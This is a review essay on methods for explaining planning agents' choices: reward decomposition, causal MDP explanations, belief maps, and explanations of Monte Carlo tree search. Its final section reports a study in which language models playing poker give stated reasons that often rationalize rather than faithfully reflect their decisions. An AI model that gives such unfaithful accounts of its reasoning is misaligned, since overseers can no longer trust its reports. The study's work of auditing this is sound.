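It is easy to write an explanation such as "three risks that add 1.5 each, on a route that saves 2" for a planner with two routes and three hazards. A planner that looks many steps ahead may weigh thousands of outcomes, so a program has to pick the few to mention. Researchers have built several programs that do this, and they differ mainly in which numbers they include.

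Most of them describe the planner's problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, the actions available in them, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward R(s, a, s′) for that step. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A solution is a policy, and the best policy's values satisfy

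V(s) = the largest, over all actions a, of Σ T(s, a, s′) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where the sum covers every possible next state, and γ, a number up to 1, can make later rewards count for less.

Suppose a delivery planner can take a motorway or a mountain road:

| Outcome | Reward | Motorway | Mountain road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives on time | 100 | 90% chance, adds 90 | 80% chance, adds 80 |
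| Accident | −500 | 1% chance, subtracts 5 | 5% chance, subtracts 25 |
| Toll | −10 | certain, subtracts 10 | none |
| Fuel | varies | subtracts 20 | subtracts 15 |
| Value | | 55 | 40 |

The planner takes the motorway. What should it tell the driver?

### The fewest outcomes that settle the choice

Khan, Poupart and Black proposed minimal sufficient explanations in 2009. These list the fewest expected outcomes needed to guarantee that the chosen action is best. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Nashed and Goldman (2022) describe the technique as an analysis of how often the agent can expect to reach states with extreme rewards.

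One can test whether a list is sufficient by assuming the worst about everything it leaves out. Suppose the motorway toll can't exceed 10 and the fuel can't cost more than 25. If the planner mentions only the 90% chance of arriving on time, a sceptic may assume that an accident is certain, which lowers the motorway's value to as little as 90 − 500 − 10 − 25 = −445. If it also mentions the 1% chance of an accident, the value is at least 90 − 5 − 10 − 25 = 50, which beats the mountain road's 40. The shortest sufficient explanation is "It expects to arrive on time 90% of the time and to have an accident 1% of the time." The accident must be included, although it is very unlikely, because assuming the worst about it could change the choice of road, whereas even the highest toll, which the driver will certainly pay, could not.

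The list gets longer when the options are close in value. If the mountain road were worth 52, the explanation would have to include the fuel as well. The guarantee also treats the value of the mountain road as given, so a driver can't learn from the explanation what is wrong with that road. The quality of the choice depends on the planner's estimates. If the true chance of an accident on the motorway is 10%, the choice is bad even though the explanation is faithful to the planner's reasoning.

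Nashed and Goldman also object to explanations that give people the relative likelihoods of events, because research shows that people use such numbers poorly.

### Splitting the value into named parts

Reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares two actions directly. The agent keeps a separate value for each type of reward instead of a single total. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, describe the result as a compact explanation of which parts of the reward should change when one action replaces another. For the two roads, the parts are:

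| Part | Motorway | Mountain road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuality | 90 | 80 | +10 |
| Safety | −5 | −25 | +20 |
| Toll | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Fuel | −20 | −15 | −5 |
| Total | 55 | 40 | +15 |

Safety alone outweighs the toll and extra fuel combined, but punctuality alone doesn't. So "It took the motorway because the lower accident risk is worth more than the toll and the fuel" is a short contrastive explanation with good fidelity, as long as the planner chooses by the total of these factors.

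The parts don't show how likely each outcome is, however. The mountain road's −25 for safety could come from a 5% chance of losing 500 or a 50% chance of losing 50, and a driver might feel very differently about the two. Someone also has to name the parts in advance. AlphaGo was rewarded only for winning, so decomposing its reward would give a single part and explain nothing.

### Searching the planner's equations for causes

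A self-driving car has stopped behind a truck. In Nashed and Goldman's example, the passenger may wonder whether it is waiting for the truck to move, waiting for a chance to overtake, or having a technical problem. Their method can search for the cause among the facts of the situation, the rewards, the transition probabilities or the values of later states:

1. It turns the relevant parts of the MDP into a graph, in which arrows show which quantities affect which others.
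2. It arranges the graph in layers, so that each layer affects only the next and the last one contains the choice of action.
3. It removes everything that can't connect the possible causes to the choice.
4. It works back through the layers and finds the sets of variables that meet the definition of an actual cause.

They use two kinds of graph. In one, the policy stays fixed and only the situation changes, so the explanation for why a car stopped might be "because a car was coming the other way". The other contains the equations that produce the policy, so changing a reward or a probability changes the values and perhaps the action. Here the explanation might be "because crossing the line carries a large penalty". Both explanations can be true, but a passenger probably wants the first and an engineer the second.

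For the delivery planner, the second kind of graph shows that the accident risk on the mountain road is a cause. If it fell from 5% to 1%, that road would be worth 60 and the planner would take it. The reward for punctuality is also a cause under the 2005 version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, which Nashed and Goldman use. Without that reward, the planner would still prefer the motorway, by 5, but the definition allows other variables to take values they didn't have. If the penalty for an accident were only 300, the motorway would lead by 7, and removing the reward for punctuality would then put the mountain road ahead by 3. With more than one cause, someone still has to decide which to mention.

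The search is exact for problems with a fixed number of steps, and for questions about the facts of the situation when there are finitely many states. For other problems, Nashed and Goldman offer approximations. The exact algorithm considers subsets of the variables in each layer. The number of subsets doubles with every added variable, so a layer of 20 variables has more than a million. Treating some variables as fixed, such as all the rewards, reduces the work, but then the method cannot identify a reward as the cause.

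The graph provably preserves the cause-and-effect relationships in the calculation that selects the action, which is a stronger argument for fidelity than most methods have. But the proof applies to the calculation in the equations, and a planner that uses a neural network may have reached the same policy through a different calculation.

In a user study, participants significantly preferred the causal explanations to those from existing methods. This is evidence that the explanations seemed plausible, but not that participants understood the planner better.

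### What did the agent expect to happen?

"It braked so that the truck could pull out" explains an action by its intended outcome. People often explain each other's actions this way. Yau and colleagues wanted to explain the actions of agents that learn by trial and error in the same way. They first proved that the values these agents learn generally don't contain the necessary information.

Their proof uses a game of two moves, each of which is up or down:

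| First move | Reward if the second is up | Reward if the second is down | Value of the first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Down | 1 | 2 | 2 |

An agent that has learned the game perfectly gives the starting position a value of 2, whether it plans to go up twice or down twice. No method that uses only this value can reveal which future the agent expects, so Yau and colleagues conclude that no explanation produced from the value after training is guaranteed to be right.

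The example supports a narrower claim. Once the agent has moved up, anyone with the rules and the full table of values can see that it will move up again. The plan is unclear from the values here only because the two first moves are tied.

An agent's table of values may not show which outcomes it expects, and chance makes this problem much harder to avoid. Suppose an action has a value of 2 and can lead to positions worth 4, 2 or 0. The agent may have learned that the action always leads to the position worth 2, or that it leads to the positions worth 4 and 0 equally often. The table of values is the same in both cases. Simulating the game would show what really happens after the action, but not what the agent learned to expect, and the two differ if its training was unrepresentative.

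The solution Yau and colleagues propose is to record the expected future during training. Q-learning, a standard method, changes the value of an action a little after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best-rated action there, and α sets the size of the change. Alongside it, the agent updates what they call a belief map:

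H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α · [1(s, a) + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

H is computed like Q, except that 1(s, a), which marks the current state and action, replaces the reward. H therefore adds up the agent's expected visits to each state instead of its expected rewards. In the two-move game, both moves have a value of 2, but the map for going up contains a visit to the upper position and the map for going down contains a visit to the lower one.

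If Q and H both start at zero, multiplying the expected visits by their rewards gives exactly Q at every stage of training. The map therefore accurately reflects the value the agent uses, including any errors in it. This guarantee applies to agents that store their values in a table, but for neural networks the map is only an approximation.

In a simplified game of blackjack, Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of experiences. The second agent stopped drawing cards too early because, as its map showed, it expected to exceed 21 more often than it should have. The explanation "It stopped because it overestimated the risk of going over" is short and reflects an expectation the agent actually learned.

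In another test, a taxi had to collect a passenger and drive to a destination on a small grid. The maps for its best and second-best actions showed two different routes of equal value, so the ambiguity in the proof also arises in practice.

Expecting an outcome isn't the same as intending it. A blackjack player with 16 may be right to draw against a strong dealer, although 8 of the 13 card values take the total past 21. Going over would then be prominent in the belief map. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) treats an outcome as intended if another action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Guaranteeing that standing on 16 also loses wouldn't make it as good as drawing, so the player didn't intend to go over. The belief map doesn't separate expected outcomes from intended ones, so "expected outcomes" would describe it better than "intended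 outcomes".

The maps also take a lot of space. The taxi problem has 500 states and 6 actions, or 3,000 values to learn, and a full map for each value would take 9 million numbers in total. Yau and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits small problems that are easy to draw. For larger ones, they suggest recording visits to concepts instead of states. A chess program could then explain that a move will lead to a pinned knight. They didn't build this or test whether people understand the maps, which are pictures that someone still has to put into words.

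### Turning a search tree into a conversation

A planner that searches before each decision already has a record of the futures it considered. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the family of methods that includes AlphaGo's search, builds its tree from thousands of simulated futures. In *Towards Explainable MCTS*, Baier and Kaisers (2020) tried to explain such trees to the people who use them. They tested their tools on the board games Connect Four and Breakthrough.

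Their explanations all involve simplifying the tree, which means choosing which moves and positions to show, and summarizing what lies below them. To summarize, the program counts how many simulations reached certain scenarios that a person has defined beforehand, such as "this piece survives". A user can then give commands such as these:

- *Explain decision* shows the principal variation with a few alternatives, describes the state of the game, and contrasts the recommended move with all the others.
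- *Why not* compares the recommended move with one that the user names.
- *Explore* lets the user walk through the tree and ask the same questions at any position.
- *Think about* makes the program search a neglected move further and report whether its recommendation has changed.

The last command exists because a good move can go underexplored for a long time if its first few simulations happen to go badly.

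Suppose a program simulates two moves 1,000 times each, and the first wins 52% of the time and the second 50%. The first move wins more often in this search tree, but if the simulations were independent, the 2-point difference would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, and a second search might easily reverse it. Baier and Kaisers use confidence intervals to choose the wording, a simple way to convey some of this uncertainty, so the program can report that a move is definitely worse, probably worse, or perhaps equally good.

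The explanations leave out other information. In Connect Four, the program colours each square by how strongly owning it correlates with winning, but a square may correlate with winning merely because the player who is already ahead tends to get it. The program also can't mention any advantage that nobody has defined as a scenario. It can report that it searched one move less than another, but not why it neglected a branch or when its preferred move changed. Baier and Kaisers leave both questions for later work. In the example with moves A and B near the start of this report, the reason for neglecting a branch was the true reason for the choice.

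The explanations were not tested on users, and progress since has been modest. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (2025) reports only a handful of approaches to explaining this kind of search, mostly for single-player games and problems known in advance.

### Checking the tree with logic

A bus dispatcher may want to know whether a passenger will arrive on time. An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, built a program that answers such questions for a planner that assigns passengers to vehicles. The dispatcher fills in a question template, and the program translates it into a formula such as

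AG (estimated time ≤ requested time + allowed delay)

where A means "on every branch" and G means "at every later point". The program checks the formula at each node of the search tree, records every violation, and puts the results into an answer template. For "why not this vehicle?", it first looks for broken rules, such as too many passengers, and then for delays.

In their example, the answer is based on about 150 simulated scenarios. It gives an expected delay of around 23 minutes, ranging from 19 to 27, and has the bus missing the requested time in about 10% of cases. The 23 minutes is an average over only the cases where the bus is late. If 10% is the true chance of being late, the expected delay over all trips is about 2.3 minutes. The 10% is also doubtful, because it is a share of the nodes in the search tree, and the search explores some branches much more than others.

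The answer also gives the vehicle's earlier stops, about four of them, as the primary reason for the delay. Only the number of stops comes from the tree. The words "primary reason" are part of the template, and none of the steps An and colleagues describe checks whether the delay would disappear with fewer stops. So an explanation whose facts can be verified by logic may still include an untested cause from the template.

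If the dispatcher asks about a vehicle that the planner hardly considered, the program runs more simulations for that vehicle. These improve the advice, but they don't make the explanation more faithful to how the planner decided. If they show that the vehicle would be late, for example, that can't be why the planner rejected it, because the planner didn't have that result at the time.

An and colleagues asked 82 people to rate the explanations in five scenarios. Participants found them easier to understand, more satisfying and more complete than a map or a picture of the search tree, and more helpful for judging the planner's reliability. The researchers didn't ask them to predict what the planner would do, so participants could have rated a misleading sentence about a 23-minute delay highly.

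In *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, An, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed questions with free-form ones, which a language model translates into logic. The program still takes its evidence from the tree, and they report strong results for accuracy and factual consistency.

### Letting a language model read the tree

Writing logic formulas for every new problem takes expert work. In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) used no formulas and gave statistics from the recorded search tree to Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta. They tested this method on FrozenLake, in which an agent tries to cross slippery ice to a goal without sliding into holes.

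For 21 questions, the language model had to identify what the user was asking before it could answer. It correctly identified the type of question in 18 cases and the state in 20, but the action in only 15. A separate component, which used fixed rules with human help rather than the language model, correctly determined every time whether the tree contained enough evidence.

To check the answers, Lu and colleagues looked for certain pieces of evidence in each one, such as the chosen action and its risk. By the count in their table, 15 of the 21 answers contained everything required. This is a very weak test of fidelity, as their own example shows. Someone asks why the agent went left, and the answer gives these figures:

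| Action | Average value | Risk in the explanation | Risk in the supporting data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (chosen) | −0.733 | not given | 58.4% |
| Down | −0.789 | 34.1% | 78.4% |
| Right | −0.761 | 60.0% | 60.0% |

In the answer, the agent rejected going down because of its high risk of 34.1%, but a few lines later the same risk is 78.4%. If the first figure were right, going down would be much safer than the action the agent chose. The answer also leaves out going up. Lu and colleagues point out that a user can't tell whether going up was impossible, barely explored or forgotten, but they don't mention the conflicting risks.

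The average values do support going left, so "It went left because that had the best average result" would have been a better explanation than the whole report. A program could have written that sentence from a template and copied the numbers without error.

### Poker players that state their reasons

A language model that plays poker leaves no search tree to check its explanations against, only the reasons it writes. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these reasons with the arithmetic of the game. Six language models played Texas Hold'em against each other and against five simple programs with fixed styles. Before each action, the model wrote a brief reason and filled in a form with its decision and the claims behind it.

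The audit relies mainly on two numbers. Pot odds are the share of the final pot that a player must pay to stay in. Equity is the player's chance of having the best hand at the end. If the pot holds 150 and a call costs 50, the pot odds are 50/200, or 25%. With an equity of 35%, calling gains an average of

0.35 × 150 − 0.65 × 50 = 20

so a model that folds because its hand isn't worth the price has contradicted the numbers. A fixed set of rules looked for contradictions and missing claims. Language models also read each decision and judged whether the stated reason was faithful or a rationalization, meaning a poorly supported justification.

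| Betting round | Decisions | Rationalized, according to the rules | Rationalized, according to the language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shared cards | 1,533 | 15% | 31% |
| After three shared cards | 411 | 27% | 61% |
| After four | 291 | 33% | 64% |
| After five | 192 | 39% | 65% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that stated reasons become less faithful as decisions become more complex. Both audits support this, but the sudden jump in unfaithfulness appears mostly in the language models' judgments. Those judgments also agreed less with the rules in later rounds, so the models doing the auditing may also have had trouble with the harder decisions.

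The equity figure can also cause errors. The program calculates it by dealing the opponents random cards, but a large bet late in the hand suggests that an opponent's cards are good. If the real chance of winning is 15%, the call in the example loses 20 on average. Folding because the hand is too weak is then correct, but the audit could mark that reason as a contradiction. Random cards are a better guess before the shared cards appear, because there has been little betting to learn from.

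Because "faithful" in this study means consistent with the action and the game, a reason can also pass the audit without having affected the decision. The models received the equity in their input, so they could repeat it correctly whatever made them call or fold.

Wang and colleagues ran one test that comes closer to measuring fidelity in the sense used here. The models kept numerical profiles of their opponents, and the researchers changed one number, such as an opponent's aggressiveness, then asked for the decision again. Averaged over the six models, about 25% of decisions changed, but about 25% also changed when the researchers repeated the question without changing anything. They argue that the changes after an intervention mostly go in the expected direction. DeepSeek-V3.2 doesn't fit this well, since it folded about 5 percentage points less often both when its opponents seemed more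 aggressive and when they seemed less so. On this evidence, I wouldn't trust a model's explanation that it folded because an opponent is aggressive.

If a model changes a quarter of its decisions when asked the same questions again, its stated reason for folding can't fully explain why it folded this time. A good poker program also varies its play, but it chooses each action at a rate that follows from the game.

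### What each explanation keeps

An explanation can preserve why one action ranks above another, how likely the outcomes are, or which future the system expects. None of these methods preserves all of this in a short text:

| Method | Ranking | Probabilities | Expected future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient explanation | guaranteed, but the alternative's value is unexplained | only for the outcomes it lists | a few outcomes |
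| Reward decomposition | complete, part by part | merged with the size of the reward | lost |
| Causal model | shows what would change the choice | can appear as causes | only as the values of later states |
| Belief map | recoverable from the rewards | kept as expected visits | kept, but without the order of events |
| Summary of a search tree | as estimated in one search | shares of simulations | the main line and some alternatives |

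To explain a choice between two actions in one sentence, I would start with reward decomposition, because its parts add up to the difference that decided the choice. When one part dominates, its main weakness is easy to repair by including a single probability, as in "The motorway scores 15 higher, and the 5% accident risk on the mountain road lowers that road's score by 25." The driver can then work out that each percentage point of risk lowers the score by 5, so the planner will switch to the mountain road once the risk there falls below 2%.
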